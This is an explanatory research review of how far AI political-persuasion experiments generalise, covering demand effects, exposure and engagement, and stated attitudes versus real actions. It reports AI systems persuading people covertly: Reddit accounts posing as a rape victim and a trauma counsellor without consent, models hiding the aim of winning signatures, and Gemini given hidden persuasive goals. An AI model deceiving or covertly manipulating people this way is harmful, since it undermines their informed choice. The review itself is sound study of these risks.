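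The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combined 252 effect sizes from 52 studies. On average, explicit cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), or about 5 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects follow a bell curve with the spread the meta-analysis reports, about a quarter of them are negative, meaning the cue moved answers away from the hypothesis.

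| Evidence | Cue | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Quidt and colleagues | Stated expectation | Answers under "more" and "less" | 0.13 standard deviations |
| De Quidt and colleagues | Request for a favour | Answers under "more" and "less" | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Winichakul and colleagues, Prolific | Request for a favour | Answers with and without the request | 0.10 standard deviations each way |
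| Mummolo and Peterson | Hypothesis revealed | Treatment effects with and without the cue | No consistent difference |
| Mummolo and Peterson, MTurk | Hypothesis and 25 cents | Treatment effects with and without the cue | 14 and 5 percentage points larger |
| Woodley and colleagues | Hypothesis revealed | Responses with and without the cue | No detectable difference |
| The meta-analysis | Various explicit cues | Agreement with the hypothesis | 0.21 standard deviations, varying widely |

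### Why these results can all be right

The experiments measure different quantities. De Quidt and colleagues compare two cues that push answers in opposite directions, which roughly doubles the gap that either cue would produce compared with no cue. Mummolo and Peterson measure treatment effects, where a demand effect that raises both groups equally cancels out. A cue can therefore move answers by several points in de Quidt's comparison without changing the treatment effect that Mummolo and Peterson measure.

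The strength of the cue matters too. Telling participants what the researchers expect gives them information, while asking for a favour or offering a cash bonus also gives them a reason to act on it. In most results in the table, answers change little after information alone and more after a request or a payment.

The null results are also consistent with a small effect. If the three Prolific experiments had equal numbers of participants, each compared about 375 informed people with 375 others. The 95% margin of error would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or 3.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Such experiments can rule out a large average effect but could easily miss a shift of 2 points. Since the meta-analysis finds effects on both sides of zero, several null results in particular settings are to be expected.

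None of this shows how strong demand effects are in an AI conversation. Announcing the hypothesis makes a real difference only if participants had not already guessed it. If nearly everyone has guessed that the chatbot is supposed to persuade them, a null result would not show how much demand was already present. Experienced panel members may guess especially quickly, and so could AI agents that take surveys in place of people. A better test would be a cue in the opposite direction, such as a statement that most people end up disagreeing with the chatbot.

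Small effects need the most caution. Winichakul and colleagues gave opposite requests to the groups they were comparing, trying to erase or reverse well-established findings. This never worked for findings with a clear direction, but in one comparison where the literature predicted no difference, opposite requests produced a statistically significant difference in both online samples. Likewise, if an AI has no real influence on the outcome, a slight demand effect could still produce a convincing-looking result in a very large persuasion experiment.

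### Asking the same question twice

Measuring attitudes before and after the conversation makes the estimate more precise, but it may also change the answers. People who see the same question again can infer that the researchers are looking for a change, and may report one. They may also remember their first answer and want to look consistent. Mummolo and Peterson cite two political scientists who did not ask the main question until their final survey because they worried that participants would feel pressured to keep their opinions stable.

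The two tendencies work in opposite directions. Suppose that participants who have changed their minds report only part of the change, holding back a fraction k for the sake of consistency, and that demand adds D points in the AI group. Ignoring changes in the control group,

measured effect = (1 − k) × true effect + D

Consistency pressure removes a share k of the true effect, while demand of this kind adds a fixed amount D, so the net error depends on how persuasive the AI is. If k = 0.2 and D = 2, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 8 + 2 = 10, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. A true effect of 2 points would be measured as 1.6 + 2 = 3.6, nearly twice its real size.

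Participants in the levers study explained their opinion in their own words before the conversation. This could have made them more committed to it, which may have strengthened their wish to be consistent.

Researchers can measure the net effect of asking the same question twice by randomly leaving out the first rating for some participants. If the treatment effect is the same with and without the first rating, that rating has done no net harm. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) made this comparison in six experiments. Designs that asked the question before and after treatment tended to give the same results as designs that asked it only afterwards, but with more precision. A later paper objected that six experiments on people who regularly answer surveys were a narrow basis for a general rule. Experienced respondents might be used to repeated questions and feel less pressure from them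 than other people would.

De Quidt and colleagues offer some further support. When the same people played a game first without a request and then with one, the gap between those asked to do more and those asked to do less was about as large as when different people played each version. Remembering a first answer did not noticeably change how willing people were to do as the researchers asked. But the games involved no attempt to persuade, and in an opinion study people may feel that changing an answer means admitting they were wrong.

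Even a good comparison of the two designs needs many participants. With 1,000 people per group, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings, the difference between the effects found by the two designs would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points. A study of that size could detect that the first rating had halved a 10-point effect, but not that it had reduced the effect by a point or two.

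### Resistance to a known persuader

Some participants push back when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. Psychologists call this reactance, a response to what feels like a threat to one's freedom to decide. When participants can tell what an AI persuasion study is testing, reactance is the main way this could make the measured effect too small.

Reactance can change participants' opinions or only the opinions they report. A participant who finds the chatbot pushy and becomes more hostile to the policy has really changed their mind, and that change belongs in the treatment effect. Another may find the arguments convincing but refuse to admit it and move the slider back to where it was, which is a negative reporting shift. If 10% of the AI group hide a 10-point change in this way, the measured effect falls by 1 point. The final rating is the same whether a participant was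 unpersuaded or hid the change.

The demand experiments suggest that deliberate defiance is uncommon. About 5% of participants defied de Quidt and colleagues' request for a favour, though refusing a polite request from a researcher is different from resisting an argument about politics. In one of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, people who were told the hypothesis were less likely to confirm it, but the result was of borderline significance and didn't recur when they repeated the experiment.

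Results from the levers study suggest that resistance was not widespread. People who initially disagreed with the chatbot had the most to resist, yet they moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for the whole sample. They also had more room to move, so the larger shift doesn't rule out resistance by some of them. Wardle and colleagues read transcripts in which some people dismissed the chatbot as naive, a reaction that an average can hide.

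How much resistance biases an estimate also depends on what the study is trying to estimate. If the aim is to predict the effect of a chatbot that people know is trying to persuade them, real resistance is part of that effect. If the aim is to predict the effect of an AI system that poses as an ordinary social media user, a consent form that says participants may talk with an AI could provoke resistance that the system would not meet outside the study, causing the study to underestimate its influence.

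### Testing for demand inside an AI conversation

The experiments by de Quidt, Mummolo, Winichakul, Woodley and their colleagues used games, news stories, descriptions of people and an attitude exercise. None of them had participants talk with a persuasive AI, so applying their results to AI persuasion means arguing by analogy. A direct test would vary what participants believe about the study's purpose while keeping the chatbot's arguments the same.

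A persuasion study could disguise its purpose by presenting the conversation as a test of how clearly a chatbot explains policies and mixing the attitude questions with others in what looks like a separate survey. If the effect were as large as in an undisguised study, demand could hardly explain much of it. Asking the attitude questions weeks later would further weaken the cue to the study's purpose, so lasting effects are also evidence against demand, though imperfect.

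Adding de Quidt's instructions to both the AI group and the control group would give bounds on the AI's effect. Researchers could also tell both groups to expect the same direction of change, which should make their beliefs about the study more similar. De Quidt and colleagues did this with their milder wording in the key-pressing task and obtained estimates within 10% of the ordinary one.

Results are harder to interpret when researchers tell some participants they are talking with an AI and others that they are talking with a person. The label can change what participants think the researchers hope to find, but it can also change how much they trust the arguments. A more informative design would have the chatbot argue against the study's apparent aim. For example, researchers might describe a project as an effort to build support for recycling and have the chatbot argue that recycling schemes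 waste money. Participants who wanted to please the researchers would then have a reason to resist the chatbot, so a shift towards its side would be hard to attribute to demand effects.

Some existing studies compare two persuasive chatbots, which is an indirect safeguard. The wish to please the researcher is less of a threat to this comparison than to one with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. In the levers study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by about 3 points more than the August 2024 version. Participants in both groups talked with a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade them, so their wish to please should have been similar and mostly cancelled out when the groups were compared. Some of its effect could remain if the more forceful version also made its purpose plainer.

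## Being paid to pay attention

Experiments on attitude change usually find larger effects than studies of people in their ordinary surroundings. *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (Hovland, 1959) attributes much of the difference to who receives the message. An experimenter gives the message to everyone in the treatment group, including people who would normally avoid it. Outside experiments, people choose what they read and listen to, and they tend to choose messages they already agree with, so they have less room to change their opinions. Hovland also noted that experimenters usually measure attitudes sooner after the message.

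Even if every participant answers honestly, forced exposure remains a problem, because participants must read or talk through a message that many would have ignored outside the study. In AI persuasion research the pressure is mild. Participants receive a fee, and the survey continues only after the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required participants to complete at least three exchanges with the chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four companies' models with campaign videos, and its survey moved participants on automatically after 500 seconds.

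Some participants take the fee without paying attention, but few quit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures of a chatbot's persuasive intent. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure, 5 quit while it was on the screen and another 10 quit before the chat began. Counting from the last page that all groups shared, about 8% of the people assigned to a disclosure failed to finish, compared with 6.3% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outside a study, someone who learns that a campaign is using a chatbot to change their politics can close the window and lose nothing. A panel study can therefore measure how much a disclosure weakens the chatbot's arguments but not how many people would leave because of it, so it probably understates the protection a disclosure gives.

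### Exposure, engagement and effect

The average effect of a persuasive chatbot on a whole population depends on three quantities:

**effect outside the study = chance of exposure × chance of engaging once exposed × average effect among those who engage**

The formula assumes that people who don't engage aren't affected, either directly or through friends who do engage. A panel study sets the first two quantities close to 1 and measures the third among everyone it paid.

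Suppose that half of a panel sample would have talked with the chatbot without payment and half would not. (The numbers are invented.) The conversation moves the willing half by 6 points and the unwilling half by 14, perhaps because most of the willing people agreed with the chatbot's position beforehand. The study pays everyone to talk, so it reports

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 14 = 10

If everyone outside the study comes across the chatbot but only the willing half talk with it, the average effect is

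1 × 0.5 × 6 = 3

Swapping the two effects leaves the panel result at 10 but raises the effect outside the panel to 0.5 × 14 = 7. The next table adds two more cases with the same panel result.

| Effect on the willing half | Effect on the unwilling half | Panel result | Effect outside if everyone is exposed | Effect outside if one in ten is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
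| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 22 | −2 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

When everyone is exposed, the gap between the panel result and the effect outside equals the unwilling people's share multiplied by their effect, which is 0.5 × 14 = 7 in the first row. In the last row, the conversation annoys the unwilling half and moves them in the opposite direction, so the panel slightly understates the effect outside. Multiplying the panel result by the engagement rate to correct for the gap gives 5 in every row, which is right only when both halves react equally.

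The error is different for someone who wants to know the effect on actual users rather than on the whole population. The panel's result of 10 points is too high for the willing people in the first row, who moved by 6, and too low for those in the third, who moved by 14.

The levers study gives some reason to expect the first pattern in politics. Participants who disagreed with the chatbot at the start changed their views most, and they might be the least inclined to begin such a conversation. But someone who consults a chatbot because they haven't made up their mind may be unusually open to its arguments, which would produce the third pattern. A panel study could estimate both effects by asking people whether they would choose the conversation over another task for the same pay, then randomly assigning them regardless of their answer. Their answers would only approximate what they would choose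 to do without pay.

Exposure can vary much more than the effect per person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that, for online content in general, the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The levers study is consistent with the second claim, since its most persuasive setup had only 1.7 times the average effect.

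### The same message in a survey and in the news

In April 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, warned that its finances had fallen below a legal threshold. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, used the announcement to compare a survey experiment with real news. In March they had given a random part of each of two national samples a short passage with the essential facts: Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018 and that of Social Security, the state pension, in 2040. After the announcement, one survey company questioned its control group again and the other questioned a fresh sample. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

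| Outcome and survey company | Reading the passage in the survey | Public as a whole, before and after the news | People likely to have seen the news, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew Medicare would run out first, Polimetrix | +15 | −2 | +13 |
| Believed Medicare was in crisis, Polimetrix | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| Knew Medicare would run out first, Knowledge Networks | +22 | +3 | +9 |
| Had no confidence in future benefits, Knowledge Networks | +4 | 0 | −6 |

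The passage raised knowledge and, in the Polimetrix sample, changed beliefs. The news had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. People likely to have seen it seem to have learned the fact, but they showed no clear sign of changing their beliefs. Barabas and Jerit found a similar pattern in a second study, on a new citizenship test.

Low exposure explains much of this. Only 53 of the 163 people whom Polimetrix questioned twice used a news source that had carried the figures. Even if the coverage had taught those people as much as the passage did, the average for all 163 would have risen by only about 5 points, too little to detect in a sample that small. Comparing people who did and didn't see the news also gives weak evidence, because they had chosen their own news sources. Knowledge Networks had not asked about news sources, so Barabas and Jerit used a college degree as a stand-in.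 None of the changes after the real announcement were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning registered voters in one city to a laboratory or field experiment, both using newspaper material. The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory. The gap narrowed when the delay between reading and answering was similar in both settings, which supports Hovland's point about timing. Some of the difference that researchers might attribute to forced exposure therefore comes from measuring the effects sooner in the laboratory.

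Competing messages further reduce effects outside a study. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* describes this as a classic criticism of priming experiments, which test whether bringing a consideration to mind changes people's judgement. A priming effect can be reliable in a survey but matter little in politics, where it fades quickly and other messages counteract it. Participants in AI persuasion studies usually hear one side for ten minutes and then answer questions.

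The lowest estimates come from election campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. This result applies only partly to AI persuasion, because choosing a candidate in a general election is a different outcome from rating a policy, and voters often have strong party loyalties. Lack of exposure alone also cannot explain a zero effect when a canvasser has already started talking to the voter.

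An average of zero can also hide exceptions. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), by the same two researchers, describes how the canvassing group Working America ran early field experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, targeting those voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polling, experience and intuition. A persuader who knows whom to approach can raise the third quantity in the formula without improving the message.

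### Pricing exposure to a chatbot

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI. They started from the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and measured acceptance in two Prolific experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In the first, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. Compared with an unrelated video, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment used a newer model, three issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and again the chatbot was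 no more persuasive than the human material.

The team then tried to find people who would talk with the chatbot outside an ordinary survey. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. A second advertisement offered $1 for chatting. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 (1.2%) typed at least one message and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of reaching 130 million American adults with the paid advertisement. If 0.9% held a two-message conversation and each conversation had the five-week effect from the panel, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Averaged over everyone reached, the effect would be 0.04 percentage points, compared with 5 points in the panel.

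| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Human video as a YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper in these figures because they rest on assumptions that heavily favour it. Survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of its effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, while assuming that the chatbot kept its whole panel effect. Had they used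 the median, the video's lasting effect would have been 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a seventh to a tenth of the chatbot's.

The chatbot probably loses some of its effect outside a panel too. In calculating costs for the Meta advertisements, the researchers counted a conversation as complete after one message from the user, whereas the median Prolific participant took four turns. They also read the transcripts and found the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta. They didn't measure how far the Meta users' opinions moved, so their trial tests engagement outside a panel but not persuasion.

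The engagement rate comes from one small university-run campaign, and a better advertisement might raise it. Models have also become more persuasive. In the later contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, AI beat expert human debaters. A model with twice the effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but that gain is small compared with the hundredfold loss when 99 in 100 people ignore the invitation. A cheaper option would be to put AI-written messages where people are already reading. Chen and colleagues mention that flooding social media might cost less than persuading people with chatbots.

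### The Reddit experiment

To avoid using paid participants, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, from November 2024 to March 2025. Their preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), objects that crowdworkers are paid to take part and know that researchers are watching. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider.

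The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the language models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every case the software generated 16 drafts and used a language model to choose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content before it appeared.

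| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI reply | 18.0% |
| Generic AI reply | 16.8% |
| AI reply trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% |

The design supports a weaker conclusion than the team's, which was that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The team randomised which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether it received an AI reply or a human one. The accounts also replied only to posts that a model judged answerable without knowledge of recent events. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped posts that were later deleted. If deletions were spread evenly across the three groups and none of the deleted posts had earned a delta, the two best rates would fall to about 8%, which is still above the human baseline but less than half the published figures.

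The posters were unpaid, but they were not a typical audience. They had written out a view and asked strangers to argue against it, so they were almost certain to read the replies and engage with them, much as panel participants would. A delta also measures something different from a change on an attitude scale, since posters can award one for a point that only modifies their view.

None of the posters had agreed to take part. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators found that the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This is a scientific as well as an ethical problem, because readers may have been responding to the invented experience rather than the argument. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule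 against AI-generated comments and said disclosure would have made the study unworkable.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. It later told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly.

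The numbers come from a short preliminary summary, written while the experiment was still running and never published as a paper. They suggest that AI arguments can persuade people who aren't being paid, but researchers can't use them to correct panel results. Other researchers can't ethically repeat the design. A version with permission might be possible, because the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

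### People who choose the chatbot themselves

Payment can also make the estimate too low if it recruits people who don't normally use the chatbot, when the real concern is its regular users. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular AI assistants had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Nobody has to buy advertisements to get these people to talk to a chatbot. When a user asks the chatbot a political question, the first two quantities in the formula are already close to 1, and the remaining question is whether this user's views would change more than a panel member's.

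Panel studies may understate how much AI persuades trusting users if some participants are already suspicious. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention*, 3,208 people from the CloudResearch Connect panel gave their views before and after talking with a persuasive model, and some read a warning first. The warning reduced the persuasive effect by about 46% (95% confidence interval roughly 33% to 58%). Suppose suspicion has the same effect as the warning, so that a trusting person moves by 10 points and a suspicious one by 5.4. If a third of a panel is suspicious without any warning, the average shift will be 8.5 points, which understates the effect on trusting users by 1.5. However, part of the 46% may be a demand effect, because participants can also infer from a warning that the researchers expect them to resist.

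Trust built up over months involves more than a lack of suspicion. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to grow more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided emotional bonds with them, but their experiments involved a single conversation. They found the chatbot equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human, so changing the label on an unfamiliar chatbot may have little effect.

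Repeated conversations could add up. If each one moves a user by a points and a fraction r of the accumulated change survives until the next, the total approaches

a + a × r + a × r² + … = a / (1 − r)

With a = 4 and r = 0.5, the total approaches 8 points, twice the effect a study would measure immediately after one conversation. This holds only if the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful once the user has heard the best arguments. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers and commentators have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate, and treats this as an assumption that needs testing.

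The effect could also be smaller in regular use than in the experiments. A user may rarely raise politics, and an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to argue for one side. People who dislike a chatbot's answers can stop using it, so its long-term users may be those who agreed with it from the start. A study that followed only those people would find high trust and strong agreement even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody.

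## Stated opinions, lasting change and costly action

Most studies of AI persuasion measure how people rate a statement just after the conversation. The stakes of that rating are low because participants give up nothing by answering, may care little about the issue, and face no consequences if they are wrong. Each of these factors can make the measured effect too large or too small.

### What low stakes do to a rating

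When their answers have no consequences, participants can claim a change they would never act on or hide a real one. Some repeat their first answer because they are too tired to work out a new one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30% of the AI group add 5 points out of courtesy and 20% hide a real change of 10 points. The courtesy raises the measured effect by 1.5 points and the hiding lowers it by 2, so the study reports 0.5 points less change than took place.

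People have probably thought little about issues that matter little to them, so a few good arguments may move them a long way. Accurate results on such issues can still overstate how much AI would change firm convictions. But indifference also makes people skim, which reduces the effect.

AI persuasion can also have large effects on opinions that participants state themselves. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied 2,193 American adults who had each named a conspiracy theory they found credible and rated its truth at 50 or more out of 100. A model then argued against the theory. Two experiments with the same method in 2024 had produced effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. By comparison, the levers study's average effect of 9.4 points would be 0.38 standard deviations on a scale with a standard deviation of 25.

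People chosen for their high first ratings tend to give lower ratings the next time anyway, because some of the first ratings were high by chance. Costello and colleagues therefore had a control group chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system. The statement that participants rated also often included evidence they had given for the theory, so admitting that one piece of evidence was wrong could look like abandoning the theory. Removing this evidence from the statement did not noticeably weaken the effect.

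Participants have little reason to check what they hear if being wrong has no consequences for them. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Someone deciding where to put their savings might look a claim up, ask a friend or wait a week, in which case a panel study would overstate the persuasive effect. A panel study can also understate it, because a person with a real decision to make may study a good argument that a panel member barely reads.

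### From agreement to action

Acting takes money, time or trouble. In a simple model, these demands set a threshold c, and a person acts if their willingness w is greater than c. If a conversation raises everyone's willingness by s, the extra people who act are those whose willingness was between c − s and c beforehand. The effect on action therefore depends on how many people were already close to acting.

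The next table assumes that willingness follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the conversation raises everyone's willingness by 0.5.

| Cost of acting | Act without the conversation | Act after it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.49 |

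The same change in willingness produces 19 extra actions per 100 people when acting is easy and about 0.5 per 100 when it is very hard. A conversation can also make action more likely without changing anyone's opinion, for example by helping a supporter plan when and how to act.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of British adults on Prolific that measured actions as well as attitudes. The studies randomised 8,412 people in September 2025 and 10,317 in March 2026. After dropouts and failed attention checks, there were 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, some of whom took part more than once.

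The study assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. About four in five talked with a model instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim. The rest discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes. To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive the campaign's emails and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

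Study 1 had six outcomes. Two were seven-point ratings of support for the petition and for the organisation behind it. The table shows the other four, along with the two actions that Study 2 measured.

| Action | Cost to the participant | Effect in Study 1 | Effect in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Personal details and campaign emails | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
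| Donating from the study bonus | Part or all of the bonus | +£0.08, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus | Not measured |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p a click | Effort | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
| Directing charity money to the organisation | None | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |

The largest effects were on signing petitions and on directing money that was not the participants' own. The effect on the clicking task, which required more effort, was about 7p per person. This effect came partly from a single petition, on child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant when that petition was excluded.

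The researchers also randomised the size of the bonus, at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. Among people offered £2 or £4, the conversation raised donations by £0.12. If the four bonuses were equally common, that is about 4% of their bonus money, and the effect among people offered £0.50 or £1 must have been about £0.04, or 5%. On these rounded figures, the effect as a share of the bonus does not appear to have fallen much as the bonus rose, though even £4 is a small sum.

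### Why attitudes and actions can come apart

If whatever changes people's ratings also makes them act, the versions of the AI that raised support most should also have produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in Study 1 (five models, each with three kinds of persuasive prompt), the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in Study 2, it was 0.18.

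Neither correlation differs detectably from zero, but both are imprecise. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation based on 15 points and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the one based on eight. Random error in each version's estimated effects also pulls the correlations towards zero, so a moderate link is still possible. Because the comparison is across versions of the AI, it cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

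The results for particular prompts are more informative. In Study 1, telling the model to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts. The effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. In Study 2 the facts prompt was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it was the worst at winning signatures:

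| Strategy in Study 2 | Effect on signing, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the participant plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies appealed to emotion, the participant's identity, anticipated regret, or evidence that individual actions make a difference. All eight increased petition signing, and the best and worst differed by only 7.5 points. Effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

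Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. Someone who already agreed with a petition may sign it after the conversation without changing their rating, and an attitude scale would miss that change. A limit at the top of the scale does not seem to explain the pattern, which held when the researchers tested for one.

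Signatures and donations are better evidence of influence than ratings, but participants may still sign or give partly because they think the researcher wants them to. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe these actions as relatively low-cost.

### AI against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts also included a donation. Their four studies comprised 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. The first three studies measured attitudes to ten British policies and compared AI with five types of human persuader, some of whom had practised on Prolific participants.

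| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI, reviewed their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and limited its messages to human length.

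For the fourth study, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Each participant talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with an AI that discussed a neutral subject (the control group), then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

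The effect in the charity study was over four times the 4.9 points of bonus in the petition study, probably because the model was asking for a donation and had a strategy designed to get one. In the petition study, the model was mainly asking for a signature.

### Giving away a bonus and giving one's own money

A donation from a study bonus is real, because it leaves the participant with less money, but it is also unusually easy to make. The money has not yet reached the participant's account, giving it away takes no card details, and some people may see it as a windfall rather than pay. But at the study's rate of about £12 an hour, £1 is worth five minutes' work, and people who join panels to earn money may be reluctant to give it up.

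Participants' extra generosity with bonus money cancels out when groups are compared if it is the same in every group, but the bonus biases the result if it also makes people easier to persuade. In the model above, many people are close to donating when the donation is small and convenient, so the same conversation produces more donors than it would if they had to take out a bank card.

The bonus can also hide part of the effect because it caps donations at £1. Between 2016 and 2023 AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. If a conversation persuaded someone to give that much, the study would record only £1. Researchers therefore cannot use the 21 pence per person to forecast ordinary fundraising, and such a forecast could be too high or too low. A better test would pay participants in full and invite them a week later to donate from their own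 account.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, put small sums at risk in a wider range of decisions. The team, from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked with a version of Gemini that had a hidden persuasive goal, or read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they could give up some of their pay for a purpose that depended on the subject:

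| Subject | What the money appeared to buy | Did AI change beliefs more than the cards? | Did AI raise spending more than the cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A donation to a campaign group | Yes | No detectable difference |
| Finance | A stake in the participant's own investment plan | Yes | Yes |
| Health | A trial of a food supplement | Only in part | No detectable difference |

Changes in belief were thus a poor predictor of whether people would pay. However, the cards were persuasive too, especially in the health experiments, so finding no difference between the cards and the AI does not mean that the AI had no effect. In finance, participants staked money on whatever plan they had just chosen, which measures their confidence in the plan as well as the AI's influence on it. People spending money outside a study can also look things up first, but the researchers stopped participants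 from leaving the browser window because a quick search would have shown that the campaign groups did not exist.

### How much change remains months later

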